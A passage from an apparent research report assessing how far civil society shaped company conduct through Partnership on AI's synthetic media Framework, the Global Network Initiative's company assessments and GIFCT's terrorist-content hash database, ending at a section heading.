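| TikTok | Creators must label realistic AI content | By early May 2023, so before the Framework or within about ten weeks of it | Unclear |
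| Bumble | New policies on AI-generated dating profiles | After the Framework | A dating app loses users to fake profiles |
| Google | Disclosures on YouTube, Search and Ads | Google announced YouTube labels in 2023 | Its own user research |
| Meta | AI labels on its platforms | May 2024 | A recommendation from its Oversight Board |

Adobe and Microsoft probably influenced the Framework more than it influenced them. The Partnership describes the Framework as grounded in existing practice, and the Framework repeatedly uses C2PA, the technical standard that grew out of the 2020 effort, as an example of good disclosure. WITNESS also took part in C2PA and led an assessment of how people might misuse the standard. If WITNESS affected what Adobe built, it may have done so through C2PA.

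Meta's labels came after the Framework, but Meta's *Labeling AI Content* links them to the Oversight Board, a body the company created to review its content decisions. The Board had considered an altered video of President Biden and recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it. Meta's first label, "Made with AI", then appeared on photographs with only minor edits, which surprised the people who had posted them, and Meta changed it to "AI info". Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* likewise credits Google's approach to the company's own user research and describes the results only as consistent with the Framework.

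OpenAI's case study is more useful than most because it has dates and admits gaps. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it began seriously discussing image provenance (ways to show where an image came from) in early 2023, at about the time the Framework appeared. In 2022, it had hired a researcher to work on watermarks for text. In January 2023, it released a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it withdrew that July because it was too often wrong. That month, it also signed a White House commitment to develop ways for users to tell whether images and sound came from AI. In October, it announced a classifier, a program that judges whether an image came from its DALL·E 3 generator. One of its goals was to match or exceed what other companies had promised. The White House and rival companies were also pushing OpenAI in this direction, so the Framework was at most one influence among several.

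The case study's title, *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image*, overstated the company's disclosure. OpenAI had not yet launched the classifier and planned to share it only with selected testers, so ordinary viewers would have learned nothing from it. The company had put off embedding data in the image files because a screenshot removes it. It later began embedding the data, as The Decoder's *OpenAI supports C2PA standard for AI images and publishes classifier* reported.

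OpenAI also complained that the Framework had no guidance on who should get access to such a tool, or on choosing between accuracy and openness. The benefit it described came from writing the case, which helped it review its own decisions. However, the Partnership wrote in its summary of the case that the Framework "provided OpenAI with guidance" on responsible disclosure. The other summaries may be similarly favorable to the Framework.

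The Framework seems to have mattered most in two cases involving smaller organisations. D-ID made a video in which avatars of five people who had died after domestic abuse urged women in abusive relationships to seek help. It obtained the families' consent and wrote the scripts with them. According to the Partnership, D-ID then re-evaluated its internal processes because of the Framework, though the summary doesn't include what changed or when D-ID made the video. CBC considered using AI to disguise the faces of crime victims and decided against it. It worried about privacy and audiences' unfamiliarity with the technology, and thought the software supplier took too little responsibility for how people used the product. The Framework supplied AI-specific guidance that CBC's journalistic standards lacked, but a cautious public broadcaster might have reached the same decision without it.

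### A request from WITNESS on consent

None of these accounts starts with a request from a civil society member, but WITNESS made one that is specific enough to trace. Its case study examined a social media account that used AI to imagine how children kidnapped under Argentina's military junta in the late 1970s might look today. The creator had not asked permission from the families or the archive that held the photographs, and had not clearly labelled the images as synthetic. The project could arguably have been exempt from the Framework's consent clause as artistic or expressive work.

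WITNESS proposed an amendment that would encourage people to seek consent whenever a real person's likeness goes into or comes out of an AI system. It did not want this to be compulsory, because consent is sometimes impossible or unnecessary. If the person was dead or missing, it suggested asking relatives or the estate.

The Partnership took up the idea but did not amend the Framework. In its March 2024 analysis, staff went further than WITNESS and wrote that creators have an obligation to seek consent even when the person depicted cannot give it. They also listed six points to inform future versions of the Framework, two of them about consent. In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) then recommended seeking consent even for publicly available data and consulting next of kin, estates or advocacy groups. Yet the Framework on the Partnership's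 website seems to contain none of the six points, although the site now lists all 18 case studies. The Partnership had planned to review the text every year, and in 2025 it promised to add the lessons from the case studies within months.

So the second link holds only in part. The Partnership included WITNESS's idea in its advice, but not in the text that companies had agreed to support. WITNESS also shares the credit with D-ID, whose case study supported the same idea.

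OpenAI is a good test of the third link because it had supported the Framework from the start and then released a product that raised this problem. Sora 2, an app that generates realistic video, came out in September 2025, three months after the recommendation. Living people could control how the app used their likeness, but users could depict dead public figures without asking anyone, and some made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. using racist language. According to CBS News' *OpenAI blocks Sora 2 users from using MLK Jr.'s likeness*, OpenAI paused depictions of King after his daughter Bernice contacted the company on behalf of his estate. OpenAI also said that representatives and estates of other public figures could ask it to stop the use of those figures' likenesses.

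OpenAI moved closer to WITNESS's position when it agreed, in a joint statement with the estate, that families should ultimately control how people use a public figure's likeness. But under OpenAI's rule a family has to find the videos and object, whereas WITNESS and the Partnership wanted people to approach the family first. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, notes that Sora continued to allow depictions of dead celebrities. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reported that OpenAI acted only after the estate's request, and no public evidence connects the decision to WITNESS or the Partnership.

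The evidence therefore does not show that the Partnership's recommendation changed any company's conduct. OpenAI broke no clause of the Framework, since the consent clauses apply to creators and to publishers that select their material. Another supporter may have tightened its consent rules without announcing it. No supporter has had to report on the recommendation, because the Partnership had finished collecting case studies before publishing it.

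### Advice on detecting deepfakes and deploying foundation models

WITNESS had also pressed for changes in an earlier project, Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a $1 million software contest that Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and the Partnership launched in 2019. The Partnership set up a steering committee to help govern the contest, building on an expert group that the Partnership says WITNESS and Facebook had co-chaired.

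When WITNESS joined the committee, it set out its aims in *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs*. It wanted people outside the United States and Europe to be able to get and use detection tools, journalists to be able to explain a tool's result to sceptical audiences, and the tools to work on the compressed, partly altered videos that fact-checkers encounter.

The committee could influence the scoring, the use of the prize money and the terms for sharing entries, but it formed too late to advise on the dataset (WITNESS, 2020). This seriously limited its influence, because detection software learns from the videos it trains on, and the dataset largely determined how realistic the contest would be. The winning entry was right only about 65% of the time on videos the contestants had not seen, according to Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights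 after Deepfake Detection Challenge*.

Partnership on AI's *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* summarises its March 2020 report on lessons from the contest. Staff and committee members recommended that journalists, fact-checkers and civil society organisations get more access to detection tools, and that developers base the tools on real conditions. They also wanted to keep the tools away from people trying to evade detection, which is hard to do while widening access. WITNESS was pleased that many recommendations reflected its concerns and those of other committee members, but remained worried about access in poorer countries.

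The request and the advice are both on record, but no company seems to have reported changing a detection tool because of them. Five years later, anlen and Wojciak (2025) found in the WITNESS report *TRIED* that detection tools still often failed in real conditions because of problems with explainability, fairness, accessibility and context.

There is even less public evidence about the Partnership's 2023 guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The guidance recommends different safeguards depending on how capable a model is and how openly its developer releases it. No public record appears to tie any of these safeguards to a request from a civil society member, and no developer seems to have published a case study on following them. One of the Partnership's 2025 research reports examines how developers document the effects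 of their models after release. Such a report can show what developers do, but showing that the guidance changed anything would require a comparison with their earlier practice and some evidence of their reasons.

### What participants told Leibowicz

Company staff who took part might know of influence that no publication mentions. In her 2025 study, Leibowicz interviewed 23 people for about an hour each. Thirteen came from institutions that had worked on the Framework, the detection contest or both: three from civil society, seven from industry and three from the media. The other ten were government policymakers who had taken part in neither, six from North America and four from Europe. She prioritized people who had worked on both projects, and several people she approached declined because of employer constraints. The study identifies interviewees only by code, so readers cannot match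 remarks to companies.

All of them thought that this kind of work went better when participants trusted each other and understood what each institution stood to gain. A media executive said that trust takes time, and that once there is enough of it people can solve problems instead of defending corporate positions. A civil society participant valued the Partnership because it was not part of any company. This person said it had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy, but "there's just enough distance there". Still, one industry participant was surprised at how hard it was to get companies to agree on even a minimum, because people were defending commercial interests. Someone from the media said that platforms and broadcasters closely guard their screen space, which makes a common label difficult.

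Participants linked trust to early involvement. A civil society advocate wanted conversations that were "early and ongoing", so that people could feel free to stretch their institution's position. Such conversations were easier to arrange between 2017 and 2022, when participants felt they had time to prepare. They became harder to arrange after the release of ChatGPT, when the press and governments wanted quick answers. In the earlier detection contest, WITNESS and the rest of the committee had arrived too late to have a say in the dataset.

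The interviewees criticized voluntary commitments most. An industry participant who had worked on them said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind" and were useful mainly for revealing why companies sign. A policymaker called them "all bogus" and said companies love the voluntary guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, because they can claim to comply while nobody enforces anything. The industry participant's remark is especially significant because it came from an insider speaking to the person who runs a voluntary framework.

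Others were more positive and saw voluntary guidance as a first step towards agreement and a source of tested ideas for later laws, though not a substitute for them. Some thought it encouraged participants to argue for better practice inside their own companies. A rights group could plausibly influence a company this way, but Leibowicz gives no example of an employee who won such an argument.

Most participants supported labels and embedded signals but thought them limited. They wanted audiences to learn how someone had made or altered an image, not just whether AI was involved. The Partnership's 2025 recommendations match this view, but Leibowicz co-wrote those too, so the two sources are not independent.

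Leibowicz works full time for the Partnership and led both projects. She discloses this in the paper, along with her professional relationships with several interviewees and her support for multistakeholder work. She did the research in her own time, for a doctorate at Oxford, and the Partnership had no editorial control over it. She added the policymakers partly because they might be more critical, and acknowledged that the paper might read like marketing for the Partnership. In her view, being close to the projects gave her more detail to examine, and the blunt remarks about voluntary commitments suggest that some people spoke freely.

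Her disclosure does not make up for the choice of interviewees, however. The 13 participants came from institutions that had chosen to work with the Partnership, and Access Now was not among them. She asked what they had learned and how working together had informed their own work, but they could answer without naming a decision that a company had made differently because a civil society member asked.

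## What the Global Network Initiative's assessments of companies found

The evidence that companies used the Partnership on AI's guidance comes almost entirely from the companies themselves. GNI, by contrast, has an outside assessor examine each member company every two to three years, and its board then decides whether the company is keeping its promises. Of the three partnerships, GNI has produced the most detailed evidence of what companies do, but most of it is confidential, and the board does not appear ever to have found that a company was breaking its promises.

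### How an assessment works

After one year of membership a company answers GNI's standard questions about itself and presents the answers to the board. This self-report is practice for the real assessment. The later steps come from Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work*, its public report on the 2021/22 assessments, and from Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024):

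1. The company chooses an assessor from a pool that GNI has accredited and trained, and negotiates the fee. In 2021/22 the pool held eleven firms and the companies chose six of them, including the law firms Foley Hoag and Venable and an arm of Deloitte.
2. The company, the assessor and GNI's non-company members suggest cases to study, usually ending up with eight. Four should concern particular government demands. The company and the assessor make the final choice, but the assessor must explain why any case suggested by the non-company members was left out.
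3. The assessor spends up to six months reading documents and interviewing staff. The company may write the first draft of most of the report, in which case the assessor has to verify it. Only the assessor writes the recommendations.
4. The company reads the draft twice, corrects errors and removes confidential material. A law firm then checks that the report gives rival companies nothing that would break competition law.
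5. Reviewers read the report, question the assessor and the company, and vote after both have left the room. They decide whether the company is making a good-faith effort to apply the principles, with improvement over time.
6. GNI publishes the decision and a summary. The company publishes its own account, in whatever form it likes, and reports back on the recommendations.

The standard questions cover how a company handles government pressure, including whether it asks for demands in writing and reads them narrowly, so that an order from one country doesn't remove a post everywhere. They also cover who decides when a local manager is unsure and whether the board hears about it. The case studies show whether staff followed these procedures when they received a real order.

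Non-company members have considerable influence over the cases. In 2021/22, 68 of the 88 cases were in response to suggestions from civil society organisations, investors and academics. This is some of the clearest evidence from any of the three partnerships that people outside the companies shaped a piece of work, though they shaped the assessments and not necessarily the companies' conduct.

### The results so far

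| Cycle | Companies assessed | Assessed for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 3 | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo |
| 2015/16 | 5 | Facebook, LinkedIn |
| 2018/19 | 11 | Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone |
| 2021/22 | 11 | BT, Ericsson |
| 2025, the start of a fifth cycle | 6 | MTN, Wikimedia Foundation, Zoom |

The 2021/22 cycle is the best documented. Assessors interviewed 114 people and read thousands of pages, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). GNI's board found that all eleven companies were making good-faith efforts. Each had a senior-led human rights function, some staff training, a way to escalate hard cases and a board that received reports on human rights.

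The decisions from the three earlier cycles also seem to have been favourable, which would make 30 out of 30 by the end of 2022. This record has several possible explanations. Companies that expect to fail may never join, and a member that expects a bad result can leave before its next assessment without the public learning why. Millicom and Telefónica were assessed in 2018/19 but not in 2021/22, although nothing public suggests that either was avoiding a bad result.

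GNI can also act on a problem before it becomes a failure. If an assessor finds a problem, the company must write a corrective action plan with a timetable. If the plan does not work, the board can place the company under special review for 120 days and extend the review as long as necessary. The published summaries contain no example of a corrective action plan, and GNI does not appear to have announced a special review of any company. Companies may have corrected serious faults quietly, or assessors may never have reported any.

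The voting rule makes a negative finding even harder. The twelve-member panel that now makes the initial decision follows the same rule as the board, so even if all six non-company members thought a company had failed, they would need three company members to agree.

The 2025 assessments covered Verizon, MTN, the Wikimedia Foundation, Google, Meta and Zoom. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes mostly strengths, with one or two recommendations for each newcomer. Assessors praised MTN, an African telecoms group, for its handbook on digital human rights but recommended simplifying it for non-expert local staff. They recommended that Wikimedia write down standard procedures for answering government demands, since it relies heavily on volunteers to govern its projects. They thought Zoom should set up a dedicated human rights function led by a senior manager.

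GNI recommended that Zoom create a function that all eleven companies in the previous assessment cycle already had. Zoom's next assessment will show whether a specific, public recommendation was enough to get the company to do so.

### Recommendations that companies carried out

Assessors made 66 recommendations in 2021/22, an average of six for each company. The largest group, 24, concerned internal governance, such as training and the structure of human rights teams. Only two concerned the reports that companies publish on government demands. The board added six recommendations, including that companies make their policies available in more languages. None of these is binding, but a company that rejects one must explain why at its next assessment.

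This makes GNI's recommendations easier to follow than the Partnership on AI's guidance, because somebody goes back and checks. For the nine companies that had been through the 2018/19 cycle, assessors recorded these steps in answer to earlier recommendations:

| Company | What assessors recorded in 2021/22 |
|---|---|
| Google | A formal human rights programme with a global head, an annual staff symposium, and training for the trust and safety and public policy teams |
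| Meta | Human rights checks in more situations, more consistent policies across its apps, and clearer information for users on data storage |
| Microsoft | Regular exchanges with LinkedIn, which it owns, on handling government requests |
| Nokia | A working group on responsible AI and a process for screening new technologies |
| Orange | A fuller transparency report with case examples, and a manager for its plan on human rights risks |
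| Telenor | Better coordinated training and closer oversight of suppliers |
| Telia | Clearer roles, a stronger process for passing on difficult demands, and privacy built into all products |
| Vodafone | Standard human rights questions in routine processes, and new checks on how staff follow its policy on police requests |
| Yahoo | Wider training and more sharing of knowledge among teams that answer police requests |

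These changes are real, and an outsider checked them. The evidence shows that the partnership adopted a recommendation and the company acted on it, but it is incomplete on what led to the recommendation and what resulted from the company's action.

Most of the recommendations came from assessors, professional firms that the companies pay. Rights groups suggested cases, questioned the results and voted on the board's own recommendations, but GNI doesn't publish who proposed what. The record is therefore better evidence that GNI influenced companies than that its civil society members did.

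The evidence also doesn't rule out other causes for these changes. Orange had to produce its risk plan under France's Duty of Vigilance law, which requires large companies to identify and prevent serious human rights abuses. European data protection law already required Telia to build privacy into its products. The changes that are easiest to credit to GNI are smaller ones that no law required, such as Google's symposium or the exchanges between Microsoft and LinkedIn, but these are also the least likely to have made much difference to users.

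The Global Network Initiative acknowledged that the new recommendations covered much the same themes as the old ones. It saw this as a sign that improvement is an ongoing process. It could also mean that companies had been adding training and staff without solving the underlying problems. The published summaries are too general to show which explanation is right.

### What the assessors and the board cannot see

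The assessors told the board in 2021/22 that they had enough information on all eleven companies. When they could not get a document, they interviewed the people involved, asked for written answers or read the text on an employee's screen. But a company may withhold material for several reasons, some of which apply to the most important decisions.

- **Secret orders.** American companies cannot disclose some national security demands, including orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. EFF left GNI largely over this problem, and no change to the procedure could fix it.
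- **Legal privilege.** A company can keep back advice from its lawyers. Lawyers staff Verizon's human rights programme, and Microsoft's human rights team sits in its legal department, so privilege could hide much of the reasoning behind a hard decision.
- **User privacy.** A company may refuse to discuss a person's case even if newspapers have already covered it.
- **Trade secrets and competition law.** The reviewers include people from rival companies, so some commercial information has to stay out.

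The board sees less than the assessor. Reviewers may read a report online but not download or print it, and they may not ask the assessor for confidential information that the report leaves out. The current rules require them to spend at least an hour on each company. The public sees even less. In 2021/22 it received a summary of about three or four pages, which the company could vet for confidential information.

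The sample is also small. A large company may receive thousands of government requests during an assessment period, and the board looks at about eight cases. The Global Network Initiative warned that these cases are not statistically representative and support no conclusion about the rest. That is reasonable for cases meant to prompt discussion, but nobody can use an assessment to estimate how often a company gives in to an unlawful order.

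An assessment does not necessarily cover the whole company. Microsoft's assessment focused mainly on its consumer cloud services, such as Bing, LinkedIn and Outlook.com, so a rights group worried about its cloud contracts with businesses and governments would learn little from the result.

Companies choose and pay their assessors, but this is a weaker objection than it looks, since they do the same with financial auditors. However, companies normally publish their accounts, which other people can check, while hardly anyone outside GNI can check an assessor's work. As a safeguard, GNI lets the non-company reviewers question the assessor directly. In 2021/22 these reviewers split into study groups of two to six people, and each group took particular responsibility for one company's report.

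### A test of procedure

Under GNI's rules, an assessment uses individual cases to check whether a company's systems work, not to evaluate how the company handled each case. Even with complete evidence, an assessment would therefore not judge how a company treated its users.

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and in July Telenor announced that it would sell its network there. The Dutch research group SOMO complained to Norway's contact point for responsible business on behalf of 474 Myanmar civil society organisations, which feared that the sale would expose customers' data to the army. These events fell within GNI's assessment period, and its board found that Telenor was making a good-faith effort. The assessor singled out the company's work with other organisations on difficult human rights problems as a strength.

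Both judgements could be right. Telenor may have weighed the risks carefully, consulted widely and still made a choice that endangered people, perhaps because every option would have. The assessors recommended that Telenor encourage more discussion, inside and outside GNI, of how to leave a conflict zone responsibly. Readers cannot learn from the assessment whether Telenor should have sold or what happened to its customers' data.

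GNI defends the good-faith test by arguing that technology, laws and government tactics change so fast that a definitive rating would soon be out of date. It says that confidentiality is necessary for frank conversation, and that publishing too much could weaken a company's ability to resist a government. The last point is a good one, because a telecoms company that describes exactly how it stalled a shutdown order may not be able to do it again, and its local staff could be punished for it.

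Some civil society members accept these terms. Juan Carlos Lara of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, praised the good-faith standard in GNI's public report and pointed out that human rights organisations help hold the companies to account. NYU's center had left over the same standard seven years earlier. GNI still says it assesses each company's "compliance" with the principles, but it tells companies to avoid the words "compliance" and "pass" when they announce their results. This at least stops them from presenting a favourable decision as a finding that they have no problems.

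GNI also argues that the steady convergence of so many different companies' policies is evidence of what it has achieved with its non-company members. GNI's influence could explain this convergence, but so could companies copying each other, hiring from the same small group of specialists or preparing for the same European laws. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a comparison with companies outside GNI.

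### The changes for the fifth cycle

GNI changed the process substantially before the assessments that began to produce results in 2025. It had grown, and a board of volunteers could no longer review every company in detail. The main changes are these:

- The Accountability Committee, which has more members than the board, now supplies the reviewers. They question the company and make an initial decision, and the board makes the final one.
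- Companies go through in groups, not all at once.
- A company may bring a current problem to the committee as a "tabletop exercise" and get advice while it can still use it. The assessor later checks that the company's account was accurate and may look at what it did with the advice.
- Companies can reuse independently checked work that they have done to comply with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act.
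- GNI reports the results each year, in its annual report.

The tabletop exercise could matter most for the influence of non-company members. Until now they have mainly discussed decisions that companies had already made, sometimes two or three years earlier. An exercise would let a rights group make a specific request before the company decides, and the assessor's later check would record what followed. However, the exercise is voluntary, and the company chooses whether to bring its hardest problem or an easier one.

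Annual reporting should also get results to the public sooner. GNI published the 2021/22 results in October 2023, two years after the period they covered ended and four years after it began. Anjum reported the 2025 results in November 2026, and the 2026 results, which include Microsoft, Nokia, Ericsson and Cloudflare, are due in 2027.

But the new timetable leaves a gap between assessment periods. The previous period ended on 1 October 2021, and the next began in April 2022 for companies due for reassessment in early 2025 and in October 2022 for those due later that year. Assessors may take cases from the months in between only as an exception. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the gap includes the first weeks of the war, and for some companies the first seven months. Few recent events have put technology and telecoms companies under more pressure from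 governments.

### What scholars have written about GNI's design

People who took part in GNI or similar bodies wrote much of the scholarship on it. Colin Maclay, then at Harvard's Berkman Center, joined the negotiations that created GNI and described them in a 2010 book chapter, *Protecting Privacy and Expression Online*. The talks began in 2006, when a congressional committee questioned Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about their work in China and members of Congress proposed a law to restrict it. The timing supports the view that the companies joined partly to avoid legislation. The threat of legislation gave the rights groups more bargaining power during the drafting than they have had since.

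*Industry-Specific Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives That Govern Corporate Human Rights Standards* (2017), by Dorothée Baumann-Pauly, Justine Nolan and colleagues, compares GNI with the Fair Labor Association, which inspects factories that supply clothing and other brands. Co-author Michael Samway led Yahoo's human rights work when GNI was founded, and co-author Auret van Heerden had run the association. The paper distinguishes between whether a body gives the right people a fair part in making its rules and whether those rules work.

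GNI's charter gives rights groups a real share of the votes, but outsiders can see little of the results. The Fair Labor Association has published findings on individual factories, including violations, while GNI has never published a full assessment report. Factory problems such as blocked fire exits are easier to disclose because they don't involve state secrets, but the comparison shows that a body funded by companies can publish bad news about its members.

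### Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine

On 1 August 2018 *The Intercept*, an American news site, reported that Google was secretly building a search app for China, code-named Dragonfly, that would hide websites and search results the Chinese government censored. Google had stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010. GNI had been founded largely because of what American companies had done in China, and by 2018 Google had been a member for ten years and had been through two assessments.

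GNI's principles applied directly to Google's Dragonfly plan. Assessors ask how a company identifies risks to free expression and privacy when it enters a country or launches a product. But that November, *The Intercept* reported that managers had shut privacy and security staff out of important meetings about Dragonfly. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked on the privacy review before leaving Google, confirmed this on the record. If the account is right, Google had good procedures and avoided using them for its most controversial project. An assessor who samples eight cases, which the company must agree to, could easily miss that.

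The GNI board's comments to Google are not public, and GNI's confidentiality rules would have prevented members from repeating them. GNI does not appear to have announced a special review, and Google remained a member. Google's third assessment took place in 2018 and 2019, during the controversy over Dragonfly. The 2021/22 public report doesn't mention Dragonfly, which had ended before that assessment period began.

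GNI's members acted more visibly outside GNI. On 28 August 2018 Human Rights Watch, a founding member, joined Amnesty International and a dozen other groups in an open letter calling on Google to drop the project. About 1,400 Google employees also signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. Senators from both parties demanded an explanation, and in October Vice-President Mike Pence called on Google to end the work.

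In December 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a House committee that Google had no plans at that time to launch a search engine in China. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project, known as Dragonfly. The most direct cause on record was an objection from Google's own privacy team. According to *The Intercept*, the team found that Dragonfly engineers had been using search data from a Chinese website that Google owned. After the team objected, the engineers lost access to the data and the work largely stopped.

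Employees, politicians and the press all pressured Google in public, but there is no comparable evidence of pressure from GNI. Human Rights Watch could have signed the same letter without being a GNI member. GNI may still have helped out of public view. Its principles gave critics a written promise to hold Google to, and that promise may have encouraged the privacy staff who objected.

Google's later actions are stronger evidence of GNI's influence. Ross LaJeunesse, Google's former head of international relations, wrote in January 2020 that he had pushed for a company-wide human rights programme, in part because of Dragonfly, and that executives had repeatedly refused. By the 2021/22 assessment, Google had such a programme, with a global head and a council of senior executives that met every quarter. Assessors recorded it as a response to recommendations from the 2018/19 cycle. Anjum reports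 that by 2025 Google had enlarged the human rights team and made the council part of its main compliance body.

The recommendation, the change and the outside check are all on record here, unlike in any of the Partnership on AI's case studies. But Google had also just been through a public scandal, a staff revolt and questioning by Congress, and a former executive had accused it of refusing to act. GNI probably helped shape the programme, and perhaps influenced how soon it came. GNI's recommendations seem unlikely to have been enough without Dragonfly, because Google had been a member for a decade and, by LaJeunesse's account, was still refusing to act.

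## Which advice the counter-terrorism forum followed

GIFCT mostly followed advice that gave its staff more to do or publish, and mostly did not follow advice that would have let outsiders inspect its database of terrorist content or share in its decisions. Its outside advisers have no vote, but much of their advice is public, and anyone can compare it with GIFCT's yearly accounts of its work. By contrast, GNI's civil society members vote on whether a company keeps its promises, but outsiders cannot see who proposed which recommendation.

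### How the hash database works and how it could go wrong

Before a GIFCT member adds the hash, or digital fingerprint, of a terrorist video to the shared database, it checks that the video fits GIFCT's taxonomy, a written list of the kinds of material that belong there. Other members receive the hash, but not the video or any data about the user. GIFCT says that a member that finds a match sends it to a human reviewer before applying its own rules, so nothing is removed automatically. At the end of 2025, 23 companies and services were using the database or connecting to it.

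The roughly 2.4 million hashes represent about 408,000 distinct items, mostly images. One item can have many hashes, probably because people keep editing and re-uploading it. The Christchurch attack alone accounts for 90,772 hashes.

A hash identifies a piece of content but doesn't show why someone posted it. If a Syrian human rights group uploads an Islamic State execution video as evidence for a future trial, the match looks the same as if a recruiter had uploaded it. A large company may have an Arabic-speaking reviewer who notices the difference, while a small one may delete every match. The rights groups that refused advisory seats in 2020 were worried about this sort of error.

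A company can also make a mistake when it adds a hash. Among the hashes labelled by type of behaviour, about 76% are for glorification of terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats. Glorification requires more interpretation than the other types, and one company's interpretation of a video prompts all the others. Members can comment on each other's hashes, but by the end of 2025 they had done so for about 2% of them, nearly always to agree. This means either that there are few errors or that few people are checking. A later reviewer might also have nothing to check a hash against, because the company that added it may have deleted its copy of the original, as its privacy rules require.

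GIFCT's annual report counts hashes but not the uploads that matched them, the removals that followed or the removals that companies later reversed, so outsiders cannot estimate how common wrongful removal is. BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021) includes accounts from political activists whose posts companies had restricted for using certain terms or naming certain organisations, though these concerned online counter-terrorism in general. The assessment described GIFCT as "one step removed" from such harms because its members make the decisions. That is accurate, but a user whose post is wrongly removed still faces a company that relied on someone else's judgement.

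### A committee that advises

In 2021, GIFCT's *Interim Terms of Reference* gave the Independent Advisory Committee the job of recommending priorities, assessing GIFCT's progress and examining the conditions for membership. The committee's chair could not come from a company or a government and would sit on the Operating Board without a vote. Governments could never hold a majority of the committee's seats, and at least twelve members would come from civil society.

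By the time of its *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025), GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee had ten civil society members, eight governments and two international organisations. Civil society had fallen below the original minimum and held half the seats. It now has a small majority, ten of 18, because the number of governments has dropped to six.

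GIFCT's board and staff do not have to follow the Independent Advisory Committee's advice, but they must give the committee their reasons if they don't. This is better than silence, and it resembles something the committee had asked for. In September 2023 the committee complained that it was unclear what happened to its advice, that the board had not consulted it on choosing a new executive director despite repeated requests, and that its chair attended board meetings but could not freely tell the other members what the board had decided. The duty to give reasons addresses the first complaint more than the other two. It does not require the board or staff to give their reasons to the public, although the board has published one written response.

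GIFCT announced a "New Independent Advisory Council" in its *News & Updates* on 18 November 2026. The council appears to replace the committee.

### The BSR assessment, item by item

BSR made more than 40 recommendations after consulting around 40 people and organisations outside the member companies, and expected GIFCT to need three to five years to carry them out. The five years ended in 2026. That May, GIFCT promised in *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026) to review what it had done with BSR's assessment, but it will be judging its own work.

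The ratings below are based on GIFCT's annual reports, policy updates and governance page, and on the committee's reports. "Unknown" means that these sources are not enough to tell whether GIFCT followed the advice. The table combines some closely related items and leaves out about a dozen smaller ones, mainly on staffing, outreach and public advocacy.

| BSR's advice in 2021 | Outcome | Evidence |
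|---|---|---|
| Adopt a human rights policy | Done | GIFCT adopted one in 2022 |
| Set up continuing checks on human rights risks | Done, late | Added to the policy in May 2026 |
| Classify content by behaviour, not by group | Done | About 92% of hashes have a behaviour label |
| Review each major incident response and publish details | Done | GIFCT assesses the human rights effects and lists every activation |
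| Explain how the database works | Done | A public guide and a video |
| Stop governments adding hashes directly | Done | Only GIFCT and members that sign an agreement have access |
| Publish human rights conditions for members and vet applicants better | Done | Six public conditions and a human rights review |
| Help smaller companies | Done | Free advice and human rights training |
| Work more closely with the United Nations | Done | Agreement with a UN counter-terrorism body in June 2025 |
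| Have the committee report yearly on GIFCT | Done | Reports for 2023 and 2024 |
| Set up formal advice and formal replies | Done | Committee reports and a published board response |
| Require companies using the database to offer appeals | Partly done | Members must hear users' appeals, but only members can challenge a hash |
| Look into outside reviews of whether hashes fit the taxonomy | Partly done | Researchers led a review of the database in 2024, apparently without checking the content behind the hashes |
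| Measure how companies use the database, with outside help | Partly done | The 2024 review covered use, but GIFCT was still promising specific measures in 2026 |
| Recruit companies from outside the United States | Partly done | Membership has grown, but the committee saw little new geographical reach in 2025 |
| Pay stipends to participants from civil society | Partly done | GIFCT agreed to cover committee members' costs on request |
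| Create a way for researchers to use the database | Not done | Access remains limited to GIFCT and members |
| Share governance of the database with outsiders | Not done | Outsiders advise through working groups |
| Make companies report how they use the database | Not done | The published condition asks only for takedown numbers in general |
| Create tiers of membership | Not done | The same conditions apply to every company |
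| Widen the range of governments on the committee | Not done | All six are now European or from Canada, Australia and New Zealand; Japan has gone |
| Review the case for a multistakeholder board after two years | Unknown | No review seems to be public, and every voting director represents a company |
| Require human review before a company adds a hash | Unknown | GIFCT describes human review after a match |
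| Set up a way to expel or demote members | Unknown | GIFCT has reported no expulsion |
| Publish minutes of board and committee meetings | Unknown | The governance page links only reports and a response |
| Promote legal protection for removed content kept as evidence | Unknown | No clear record of such work |

GIFCT followed 11 of the 26 items, a respectable share, though some were easy to follow. BSR's advice to keep governments out of the database may have described an existing rule. The change to behaviour labels also came after GIFCT's own 2021 study of its taxonomy, so BSR's advice was at most one cause. BSR treated continuing checks as central to respecting human rights, but GIFCT took five years to adopt them.

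Three of the five items that GIFCT did not carry out concern the database. GIFCT may have good reasons for keeping it closed, since anyone who could query it could test whether an edited video escaped detection, and the material behind the hashes is often illegal to hold. But BSR asked only for a process for giving researchers access, which GIFCT could have limited to a few vetted people. Requiring companies to report how many uploads matched a hash, and how many of those they removed, would have revealed nothing useful to terrorists.

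The assessment is weaker evidence of civil society influence than it might appear from the number of completed items. BSR, a consultancy hired by GIFCT, kept the names of the people it consulted confidential, so outsiders cannot trace a recommendation to a particular rights group. BSR also examined only GIFCT, not what individual companies did. A completed item usually shows a change at GIFCT's small secretariat, and further evidence would be needed to show a change at Meta or YouTube.

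### The committee's 31 recommendations for 2024

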